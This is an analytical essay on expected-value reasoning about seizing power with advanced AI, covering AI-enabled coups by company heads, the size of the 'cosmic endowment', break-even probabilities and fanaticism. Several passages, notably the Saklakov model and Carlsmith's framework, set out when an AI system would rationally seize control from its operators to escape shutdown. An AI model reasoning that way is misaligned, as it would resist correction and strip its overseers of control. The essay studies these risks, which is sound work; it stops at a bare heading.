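# Expected-value reasoning about seizing power when the prize is control of the long-term future

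## What is the prize, and why would anyone risk everything for it?

A person who gained sole control of sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be able to decide how humanity uses its resources for a very long time, perhaps as long as humanity exists. Prison or even death can seem a small loss compared with a prize that large. By this expected-value reasoning, a ruthless but rational person might try to seize power even if the attempt would probably fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, identifies the people most likely to try as leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. Heads of AI companies are the newest of these groups, and there is the least historical evidence about them.

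The prize is lasting control over how the long-term future's resources are used. A power seizure is an illegitimate attempt by one person or a small group to take control of a state or of the world, here with the help of AI. A military coup is the familiar version without AI. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do nearly every job for less than a worker's wage would qualify. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A country would have one if it could safely disarm every other country at will.

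In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to the decision-maker, each multiplied by its probability. For someone who values every dollar equally, a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 is worth $100. A risk-averse person prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff, and so would rather have the $100 than the one-in-ten chance. Most people are risk averse about money, and much of the dispute is about whether they would still be risk averse when the stake is control of the long-term future.

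### Total and lasting control

No tyrant in history has held the kind of control at stake in this argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall, and workers can go home. Large undertakings need many such people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, republished by The Cognitive Revolution as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson told Gus Docker that a dictator has to share some power and make compromises because revolt is always possible.

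Advanced AI could end this dependence, but only once AI systems and robots can fully replace soldiers and officials. As long as AI only helps these people do their jobs, the ruler still needs them and has to bargain with them. Davidson describes the change to full replacement as a phase shift. General strikes and civil disobedience lose their force if machines can take over the participants' work. In Forethought's account, a successful coup leader could go on to replace even loyal supporters with AI, which is a risk for anyone considering joining a coup.

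A further claim is that total control could last. Ordinary regimes end because rulers grow old, heirs quarrel and generals change sides, but Davidson and his co-authors think that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. On this view, the goals can outlive the ruler because copies of a piece of software do not age. Control could also extend beyond one country. Very rapid AI progress might give the leading country extreme dominance over all the others, so whoever seized that country would in effect control the rest.

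To control the long-term future, a seizer must take over a state, make that state dominant over the world, and make the regime permanent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed the second step in a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post in an online reading group. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing everyone else's.

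80,000 Hours lists other ways power might stay spread out. The feedback loop of AI improving AI might never start, or might stall and let the laggards catch up, and commercial competition might leave many groups with strong systems. Also, no one is close to controlling the world today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so even a group that captured the most powerful government would not yet be making all the important decisions.

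The possibility that rivals catch up or the state confiscates the company lowers the seizer's chance of winning but not the size of the prize. Doubts about whether control would be permanent reduce the prize itself. Control that lapses after forty years amounts to an ordinary dictatorship with better technology, so the enormous numbers that follow do not apply to it.

### The size of the prize

The "cosmic endowment" is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries the rest permanently out of range. The usual figures for its size come from a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *How big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the passage.

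Bostrom imagines self-replicating probes that travel at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light. They could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, according to an entry by Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum. If one star in ten has a planet that is habitable, perhaps after some engineering, and each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each life lasting a century, then each planet has room for 10¹⁶ lives. At the upper end of the range there are 10¹⁹ such planets, for a total of 10³⁵ lives.

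Bostrom considers this a great underestimate. A civilisation could build habitats in open space instead of waiting for suitable planets, and it might run minds on computers. If collectors around every reachable star fed most of its energy to efficient computers, those computers could perform at least about 10⁸⁵ operations in total. *Superintelligence 8* gives this as the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, at around 10²⁷ operations each.

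Both numbers estimate how many lives physics would permit under certain assumptions, not how many there will be. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, repeats them as the closest precedent he could find, and says that nobody had yet seriously tried to estimate the expected number. Bostrom's larger figure also assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilisations. One reader of the reprinted passage objected that expanding aliens might leave humanity with a far smaller share. Another replied that one could divide by a thousand or so. That reduction hardly matters, because it would still leave about 10⁵⁵ lives.

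The same readers object, more convincingly, that digital beings might be so unlike people that counting them in human lives gives a false precision. The exponents do seem to deserve little trust, but the argument for seizing power only requires them to be very large. With the smaller figure, 10³⁵ lives, a one-in-a-million chance of success has an expected value of 10²⁹ lives, and the loss of one executive's liberty is negligible by comparison.

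The figures in that multiplication measure what the ruler would control, but the decision to seize power depends on what that control is worth to the seizer. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist, and trusts nobody else to bring them about, might value the endowment roughly in proportion to its size, but someone who wants comfort, admiration and a very long life would have no use for more than a small fraction of it.

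### Who is close to it, and how likely is it?

Very few people are close to winning this prize. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. A small number of people run each organisation.

On 26 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic applied to list its shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). The filing creates five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The seven are the company's co-founders. Their majority covers general shareholder matters, but a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, *Anthropic's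 IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

Outside shareholders will have very little say, but seven people jointly hold the majority of votes, and the trust has some power over the directors. Voting control of a company gives far less power than control of a state, though it does mean fewer people can block the holders' decisions.

There are few estimates of how likely a seizure is, and they rest on the judgement of people who have thought about the subject, not on a statistical record. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that members of that forecasting group put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over first. The chance is higher if seizures by a small group are included.

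In the interview with Docker that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years was about 10%. He was thinking of the United States, and of coups by presidents as well as company heads. Leaving AI aside, he put the risk from existing political trends at around 2%, so on his numbers AI accounts for most of the risk. The two estimates overlap, but this only weakly supports either, because they cover different people and rest on different conditions, and only Davidson's has a time limit.

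Both are also estimates of the chance that a seizure succeeds, which is the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A figure of 10% could mean a 20% chance of an attempt that works half the time, or an attempt that is certain to happen but has a 10% chance of working. Failed coups are much more likely in the second case. Someone deciding whether to seize power needs only the chance that an attempt would work, and neither estimate gives that separately.

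### Bostrom's reasons for restraint

The argument in its present form goes back to chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in the section "From decisive strategic advantage to singleton". A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Bostrom asked whether a project that already had a decisive strategic advantage would use it to take over, and he gave five reasons why human beings might hold back. His earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* includes among the outcomes to avoid one in which a state, an elite group or a single person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity.

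He was contrasting humans with machines. A superintelligent AI might lack all of these restraints, he argued, and so would be more likely to take control. He discussed human restraint as background to that argument and supported it with general observations about people and states, without any study of how leaders decide. Whether each of his reasons applies to a particular chief executive is best treated as an open question.

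Bostrom's first reason is that human appetites for resources level off. Some people may have bounded utility, a scale of value with a ceiling. He observed that a person will not normally stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will not risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. But these are both fair bets, in which the average payoff equals the stake, and even a mild dislike of risk is enough to refuse them. We can infer little from such refusals about what the same person would do if the possible gain were many trillions of times the stake. For that, we would need to know whether a founder's scale of value has a ceiling, and how far it lies above the life of a successful billionaire.

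People may also not be maximising anything. They may settle for an outcome that is good enough, which economists call satisficing, or refuse certain acts whatever the payoff. Bostrom suggested that people often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role, so that a president does what presidents do. If company heads are mostly like this, expected utility could favour a seizure without anyone attempting one. Whether they are is an empirical question that armchair reasoning can do little to answer.

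Uncertainty also tends to make people hesitate before an irreversible act that breaks norms and has no precedent, because revolutions that overthrow the old order often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. But this effect depends on people noticing how little they know, and founders may be selected for not noticing. Uncertainty about a rival's plans could also have the opposite effect, by making it feel dangerous to wait.

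Conspirators also have a coordination problem. Bostrom imagined a group of a hundred, of whom sixty could seize power and shut out the other forty. Then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the last fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. This looks like the most robust item on the list as long as a seizure needs many people. It is also the item that Forethought's argument challenges most directly, since someone who uses AI in place of accomplices has fewer people to fear.

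The last reason is the loss conquest would bring, which for Bostrom was moral and human as well as economic and political. In his example, the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, that loss would have been almost unthinkable. He added that a large enough technological lead would reduce it, and that a bloodless takeover would be much more tempting than a war. A chief executive may therefore feel less restrained as the company's lead grows.

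Bostrom's question concerned someone who already has the advantage. A chief executive deciding whether to try for it also faces the risk of losing, which Bostrom's list leaves out. How much that risk should weigh depends on the odds, what happens to those who fail, and how good life is for someone who never tries.

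## When does attempting a seizure beat staying put?

Someone weighing a seizure of power can stay put and keep the life they have, which has utility S for them. If they try, they either win, with utility W, or fail, with utility F, which might mean prison or death. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Its expected utility is pW + (1 − p)F, so trying beats staying put when

pW + (1 − p)F > S

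p > (S − F) / (W − F)

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by W − F turns the first line into the second. The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Its numerator is how much worse a failed attempt would be than staying put, and its denominator is the difference between the best outcome and the worst. The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to all three utilities, or doubling them all, leaves the fraction unchanged. The table sets S at 1.

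| Utility of winning | Break-even if F = 0 | Break-even if F = −9 |
|---|---|---|
| W = 10 | 10% | about 53% |
| W = 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Moving F from 0 to −9 makes failure ten times as bad, since the drop from S grows from one unit to ten. When winning is worth 10, this raises the break-even probability from 1/10 to 10/19, so the attempt needs better than even odds. When winning is worth a million, the break-even probability also rises about tenfold, but only to about 1 in 100,000. Raising it to 10% would take an F of about −111,000. No court can impose a punishment 111,000 times as bad as the one in the middle column, so a large enough prize outweighs the penalty for failing. Whether anyone actually values winning that highly is a separate question.

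Research on coups uses a similar threshold. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) models citizens who each receive an imperfect signal of how likely a coup is to succeed. At one critical signal, a citizen is indifferent between joining and staying out, and the citizen's belief about the chance of success is a break-even probability. The study uses data on coup attempts and success rates to separate the benefits of overthrowing a regime from how feasible it is. This distinction also matters for AI companies, because a growing technical lead might make the prize look larger or the attempt look easier, and anyone trying to reduce the temptation would want to know which.

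### What a winner actually gets

The formula uses a single value for winning, as if taking power guaranteed the prize. In practice, a new ruler might lose control to a rival country or a countercoup. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models states racing to build AI, also treats winning as all or nothing. It argues that any mixture of better and worse results can be replaced by some single probability of a very good one without changing the conclusions. So suppose that a successful seizer has an even chance of keeping control, and otherwise ends up no better off than someone whose attempt failed. With F at 0, this halves the value of winning and doubles the break-even probability, from 10% to 20% for the small prize and from one in a million to two in a million for the large one. This much doubt about keeping control matters a great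 deal when the prize is 10, but hardly at all when it is a million.

A more serious doubt is whether the winner could use the prize. A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems could lose the state to those systems unless they were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued the goals their controller intended. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

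The risk of misaligned superintelligence weighs less against an attempt than it first appears to, because people who stay put face it too. If companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, and a misaligned one would be as bad for the would-be seizer as a failed coup, then the risk shrinks S and W in the same proportion and leaves the break-even probability unchanged. Only the extra risk from the seizure counts against it, for instance because the seizer has to hurry or loses the engineers who would have caught the problem.

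The value of winning also depends on the route. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives the example of a peaceful, flourishing kingdom. Many people would like to be given control of it, but if the only way to take it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons, they would win a wasteland. In a company head's formula, W should therefore be the value of ruling the world that a particular attempt would leave behind, not of ruling the world in general. The damage matters most to someone who wants to enjoy the result soon, whereas a ruined economy might only delay someone whose main aim is to expand into space.

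### How much patience the argument needs

Most people give a benefit less weight the longer they have to wait for it. Economists describe this with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to a benefit one period away compared with the same benefit now. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 a year values a benefit due in a century at about 37% of what it would be worth to them now. With a factor of 0.9, the figure is less than 0.003%.

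Suppose the prize is worth 1,000,000 and arrives a century after the seizure, again with F = 0 and S = 1. The break-even probability is about 1 in 366,000 for the more patient person and nearly 4% for the less patient one. This difference in patience raises the threshold almost 14,000-fold, whereas making failure ten times as bad raised it only tenfold. A discount factor of 0.99 is patient only by the standards of a human lifetime. If the prize takes a thousand years to arrive, the person with that factor needs more than a 2% chance of success.

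Nearly all the stars in Bostrom's estimate are more than a million light-years away, so no probe could reach them in less than a million years. To anyone who discounts at even 1% a year, those stars are worth practically nothing. They can only motivate someone who hardly discounts the future, perhaps out of a moral conviction that lives count equally whenever they occur. Someone impatient might still want the parts of the prize that come quickly, such as wealth, obedience and medical treatment to extend life, but then W is only the value of being a very successful dictator. Because failure usually comes quickly, impatience also shrinks the prize more than the punishment.

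In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) derives a patience threshold for an AI system that its operators might switch off. The AI earns a reward of 1 each period. If it cooperates, the operators shut it down permanently with probability q each period, so cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − d(1 − q)), where d is the discount factor. If it seizes control, it takes a one-time loss of C, earns nothing in the period of the takeover, and is safe from shutdown afterwards, so seizing control is worth d / (1 − d) − C.

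With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown in each period, staying put is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth about 99 − C, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' reward to be rid of its operators. With a factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up less than four. With a factor of 0.5, it would not seize control even if C were zero and the risk were 50%, because it values the current period's reward more than the future it would protect by giving up a turn. When C is zero and the risk is 1%, seizing control is better only if the factor is above about 0.91.

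Two features of this model stop it from applying directly to a person. The attempt always succeeds, which makes seizure look too attractive. But the AI also earns no more after taking control than before. It gains only security, so the model leaves out everything that makes the prize large for a human being. Saklakov chose the discount factors to illustrate the formula, not to measure anyone's actual preferences. The idea that staying put may not last does apply to people. A chief executive can be dismissed, so S should be the value of a job that one might lose.

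### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith developed his framework to ask when an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. He thought earlier writers had moved too quickly from "power would be useful to it" to "it will seize power", and he distinguished five factors in the decision. Four of them correspond to terms in the simple formula. Non-takeover satisfaction (S) is how much the AI values its best peaceful option. Ambition (W) is how much it values the position it would hold after succeeding. Failed-takeover aversion (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and success probability (p) is its own estimate of its chances. The formula has no term for the fifth factor, inhibition, which is how much the AI dislikes the things it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.

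All five apply to people, and Carlsmith used a human example to explain his 2025 revision of the framework. An employee is considering hacking her company's payment system and thinks she has about an even chance of success. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million but will have to move abroad and live under a false identity. At even odds, the formula implies that the theft is worth attempting only if she would gain more from life as a rich fugitive than she would lose by getting caught, both compared with her present life. Many people who would love to have $10 million would not meet this condition.

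She may also hate the lying and stealing. Suppose this lowers her payoff by an amount I whether or not the theft succeeds. The break-even probability becomes (S − F + I) / (W − F). Setting I at 1, as bad as failure in the simplest example, doubles the threshold, which for a prize of a million means two in a million. A finite aversion is therefore no better a deterrent than prison, because a large enough prize outweighs either. A refusal that holds whatever the payoff would stop her, and Carlsmith compares inhibitions to moral rules of roughly that kind. For a company head, such a refusal may well be the deciding factor, and it is the hardest one to observe from outside.

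Some of the surrounding argument applies less well to human leaders. Carlsmith observes that classic accounts of AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that the AI can win very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failing, because it will not fail, and can choose a route that violates none of its inhibitions, so almost any ambition is enough to make it try. Without the assumption, he argues, one has to look in detail at what the AI wants and what it could lose. The same is true of a human leader who still depends on staff, suppliers and a government that could stop the attempt. Such a leader has to take F into account, and may find that every available route involves something they would refuse to do.

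Developers can also try to shape an AI's motives through training. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. But a founder who is already running an AI company is long past that teaching, so other people can mostly only change the options the founder faces.

The framework also applies only if the agent considers a takeover. Someone asked to fetch a coffee does not think about conquering the world to make sure they get it. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson stressed that he did not think anyone at the leading AI companies was explicitly planning a coup. The host described a risk that grows step by step, out of strong incentives, fast-improving AI and the ordinary wish for more influence. A single choice between S and a gamble on W describes that process poorly, because a leader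 could take many small steps, each for its own good reason, without ever comparing the two options.

### Is the lawful route better?

So far S has been small compared with W, which may be wrong for the people in question. The head of a successful AI company has money, status, absorbing work and considerable influence over an important technology. If F is 0 and staying put is worth half as much as winning, the break-even probability of success is 50%. If staying put is worth nine-tenths as much, the break-even probability is 90%, and a worse F raises it further. Carlsmith makes the same point with Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make at least one paperclip. Taking over the world would let it check and recheck that the paperclip exists, but the plan would lose most of its appeal if it carried even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed.

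The AI researcher Matthew Barnett turned this into a general argument in a comment beneath Carlsmith's post. He argues that even an agent with very strange goals may do better by gaining power lawfully. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of them. A violent takeover would use up resources in a war and give everyone else a motive to fight back, including other AIs whose plans it would disrupt. It might also fail, and the AI could then be shut down or heavily punished. He thinks trade and compromise will usually look better to any agent with some aversion to risk.

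In the longer discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argued that a takeover can be irrational even when it is easy, because its gain over a compromise may shrink as takeover becomes easier. An AI might calculate that conquering the world would leave it one paperclip worse off. He added that if powerful agents always had reason to overthrow those whose values they did not share, history would contain far more attempts than it does. He wrote that his own values do not fully match almost anyone else's, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

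The rarity of past attempts to rule the world is weak evidence about what people would do if the chance of success were 5% and they needed hardly any help. Until now, anyone who wanted to do so has needed the cooperation of millions of people, and the chance of success has been close to zero.

The rest of Barnett's argument is stronger for a founder than for the AIs he had in mind. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, noted that it fits into Carlsmith's framework as a claim about non-takeover satisfaction, or S. A commenter called RobertM objected that an AI with values unlike ours would put almost no value on its best peaceful option. That is hard to believe of a billionaire with a family and a reputation. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people. A founder already has the freedom to own property,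 make contracts and lobby governments.

The head of an AI company who could dominate a country by legal means would have little reason to seize it, but the country might end up in a similar position to one that had been seized. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, imagined a lawful catastrophe in which AIs get politicians to legalise the heat pollution from their factories and then boil the oceans.

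The best reply to Barnett is that trade and law protect the weaker side only while the stronger side needs it or can be hurt by it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI and humanity bargaining over how to divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about people will never leave them a larger share than the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation plus the fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. If output would fall by 30% without them and they could destroy another 10%, their share is at most 40%. Once machines can do all the work, the 30% becomes zero. The 10% also shrinks unless people's capacity to do damage grows as fast as the AI's output. Mohseni compares people in this position to horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared once farmers had tractors.

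The theorem is about AI, but Mohseni extends it to people. If AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else. Relying on the law raises the same problem with whoever enforces it, and after full automation the enforcer may be another AI.

Mohseni assumes without proving that capable AI will stop needing people and become harder for people to hurt. He accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything from people could leave them alone, and that satiable preferences would make people much easier to protect. But he argues that a ruler who is indifferent to other people would have no reason to provide for them, even if growth made doing so inexpensive, as many hope.

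*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is closer to Barnett's position. In its model, a superintelligence that is misaligned, greedy and stronger than humanity may still limit what it takes, like an autocrat who keeps his subjects productive so that there is more to tax. The worst outcome requires three conditions at once, one of which is that humanity can't impose credible sanctions. This is somewhat reassuring about life under a ruler, but it isn't evidence that nobody would seize power, since a ruler who limits what he takes still holds power.

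A commenter on *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai* thought that a sufficiently powerful person who cared nothing for the freedom or welfare of others would plausibly try to take control, but found it hard to predict what someone who cared somewhat would do. Most company heads presumably care somewhat. They also still need their employees and still have a government above them, so under Barnett's argument they have good reason at present to stay within the law. That reason will weaken as their products take over the work, because the people they now have to bargain with will have less to offer and less power to punish a seizure.

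## Does an enormous prize justify any small chance of winning it?

If failure is worth 0 and staying put is worth 1, the break-even probability is 1 divided by the value of winning. So however small someone's chance of winning is, a big enough prize makes the attempt worthwhile. Many people take a conclusion like this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about where the flaw lies since the early eighteenth century, mostly using examples about coin tosses and muggings.

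### The St Petersburg game, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 2, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Each payoff is twice the previous one and half as likely, so each adds 1 to the expected payoff. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected payoff is infinite, even though half of all players win only 2.

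The original game's prizes were money, and one can reply that an extra coin means little to someone who is already rich. But if utility has no limit, the prizes can be set in utility instead, and the reply fails. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a strange result. Every possible prize is finite but a ticket's expected utility is infinite, so a player would always swap their winnings for a fresh ticket, and would know this before the first toss.

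In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but the mugger raises the promised reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. Because Pascal maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility, he has to hand the wallet over.

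*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism roughly as the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that a chance of getting it with that probability is better than the sure good. Ranking options by expected utility implies fanaticism if utility is unbounded. Suppose the sure good is worth 1 and the chance of getting the larger good is one in n. Because utility is unbounded, some outcome is worth more than n, and a one-in-n chance of that outcome has an expected utility above 1.

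A chief executive with a 5% chance of seizing power, however, has far better odds than Pascal. At 5%, an attempt is worthwhile if winning is worth more than 20 times as much as staying put. The estimates from Davidson and the AI Futures Project were also in percentages, not billionths, and they allowed for the possibility that nobody tries. If they are anywhere near right, a founder could find an attempt worthwhile without being a fanatic. Fanaticism matters more for the much larger number of people whose odds are far worse.

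### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in the chance, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

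There are three possible responses. Someone who takes every deal is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they refuse an increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value gambles has to accept at least one of these.

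One argument makes refusing a deal look less sensible than it sounds. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, but in one out of every hundred cases where it switches on, it saves only 999. The redesign is surely an improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten and saves one fewer in the rare failure. After a thousand redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, so was the whole series, yet a timid theory can imply that the original machine was just as good as the final one.

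Wilkinson adds two more objections to rejecting fanaticism. Suppose that at some tiny probability, no prize could beat even a trivial benefit for sure. Then between that probability and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that a vast prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Avoiding this jump requires letting preferences between gambles change when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount, which he finds just as implausible for moral value. He also objects that if we reject fanaticism, the best choice can depend on how much good the world already contained, so we may have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. He concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than these consequences.

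Fanaticism has serious problems besides the trouble with the St Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good that is certain. Wilkinson gives the example of a $2,000 donation to speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of letting life continue forever. Someone who reasons like this should care less about ruling 10³⁵ lives than about whether ruling makes an infinite payoff more likely, and so might have little interest in a coup.

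Fanaticism applies to disasters too. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states the view as including the claim that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Suppose that an attempt to seize power has a chance r of causing a disaster as bad as the prize is good. With the other values as before, the attempt is worthwhile only if p − r > 1/W. When W is a million, the right-hand side is almost zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether p is larger than r. A 1% chance of success does not justify an attempt with a 1.1% chance of such a disaster, however large the prize is.

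How plausible it is to reject fanaticism also depends on whose good is at stake. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and don't make enough decisions to expect a one-in-a-billion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this objection has some force when people choose for their own benefit, but thinks it is weaker in morality, where many people's choices together determine how the world goes. But attempts to seize power don't average out in the way his argument requires. If a thousand people each take a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruling the world, there can still be only one ruler, and the others' failed coups may do a lot of damage.

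### A ceiling on value

The three most discussed ways to avoid fanaticism are capping utility, ignoring very small probabilities, and giving extra weight to bad outcomes. The table shows the chance of success each would require to justify an attempt to seize power, with F set to 0 and S to 1.

| Rule | Prize worth 10 | Prize worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
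| No outcome counts for more than 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Chances below 1 in 10,000 count as zero | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Probabilities squared before use | about 32% | 0.1% |

If no outcome can be worth more than twice the status quo and failure is worth 0, an attempt to seize power needs better than even odds to be worthwhile, however large the universe is. If the status quo is worth 1 and failure is worth −9 (F = −9), the chance of success must be above 10/11, or about 91%. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the general rule that a sure outcome is better than any gamble between something better and nothing if the chance of winning is below the sure outcome's value divided by the highest possible value.

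A ceiling of a million would still justify gambling on a chance of slightly more than one in a million, so the case for gambling depends on how close the person already is to the ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of wanting to be richer than as many people as possible. The richest person alive has already satisfied that desire completely. A founder with such desires could be more than halfway to the ceiling and would be foolish to risk prison.

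The usual objections to bounded utility are weak when it describes what one person wants. Beckstead and Thomas ask us to compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the upper bound, the first toss is better, because avoiding the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years. This would be absurd if the years belonged to billions of different people, but it is much less absurd for a single person who finds it hard to care about anything beyond the first ten billion years. Wilkinson also accepts that someone may value a hundredth apple less than the first, but objects to treating moral value the same way.

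MacAskill and Assadi at first find it intuitive that moral value has a ceiling. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, living on a restored Earth and elsewhere if they choose. No possible future seems good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If this intuition is right, a future confined to a small part of space could have a large fraction of the value of the best possible one, and nobody would have a moral reason to risk it by trying to seize the rest.

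Putting a ceiling on value creates serious problems, one of which directly affects the argument about seizing power. Suppose x units of good are worth x/(x + 1), so that no total can reach 1. The world gets one unit if an altruist does nothing, a million if the altruist's attempt to seize power succeeds, and none if it fails. The attempt then breaks even at a 50% chance of success. Now suppose that distant galaxies already contain a billion units of good, which nobody here can affect. Every outcome is now close to the ceiling, where the curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so gaining a million units is worth almost a million times as much as gaining one. The break-even probability falls to about one in a million, roughly 500,000 times lower than before, even though the attempt would have the same effects on our world. The ceiling therefore makes the attempt much harder to justify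 only if the altruist believes that the rest of the universe contains little of value.

There also seems to be no limit to how bad an outcome can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse, even to people who doubt that a utopia ten times the size would be much better. There are roughly 10²² reachable star systems. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if a utopia is already close to the upper limit of value but suffering adds up without limit, even a one-in-10²² chance of the worst possible use of those stars could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who held this view would have to reject a power seizure that added almost any risk of a permanently cruel regime.

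MacAskill's Saturation View is meant to justify a ceiling without these problems. On this view, variety is valuable in itself, and near-copies of already abundant experiences add less and less. The value of the future levels off because there are only so many different kinds of good experience. This gives a principled reason to stop dealing with the devil, because at some point multiplying the amount of happiness by ten only produces more of the same. Distant civilisations affect the calculation only if their experiences closely resemble ours. But if suffering levels off in the same way, then once there is enough of it, adding more of the same kind hardly matters. MacAskill considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it, and that treatment should worry anyone who imagines a ruler applying the view.

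Even an altruist who favours a ceiling may not be much protected by it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who are unsure which theory of value is right, and who weigh the theories by expected utility, must be reckless if they give recklessness any credence at all.

### Ignoring very small chances

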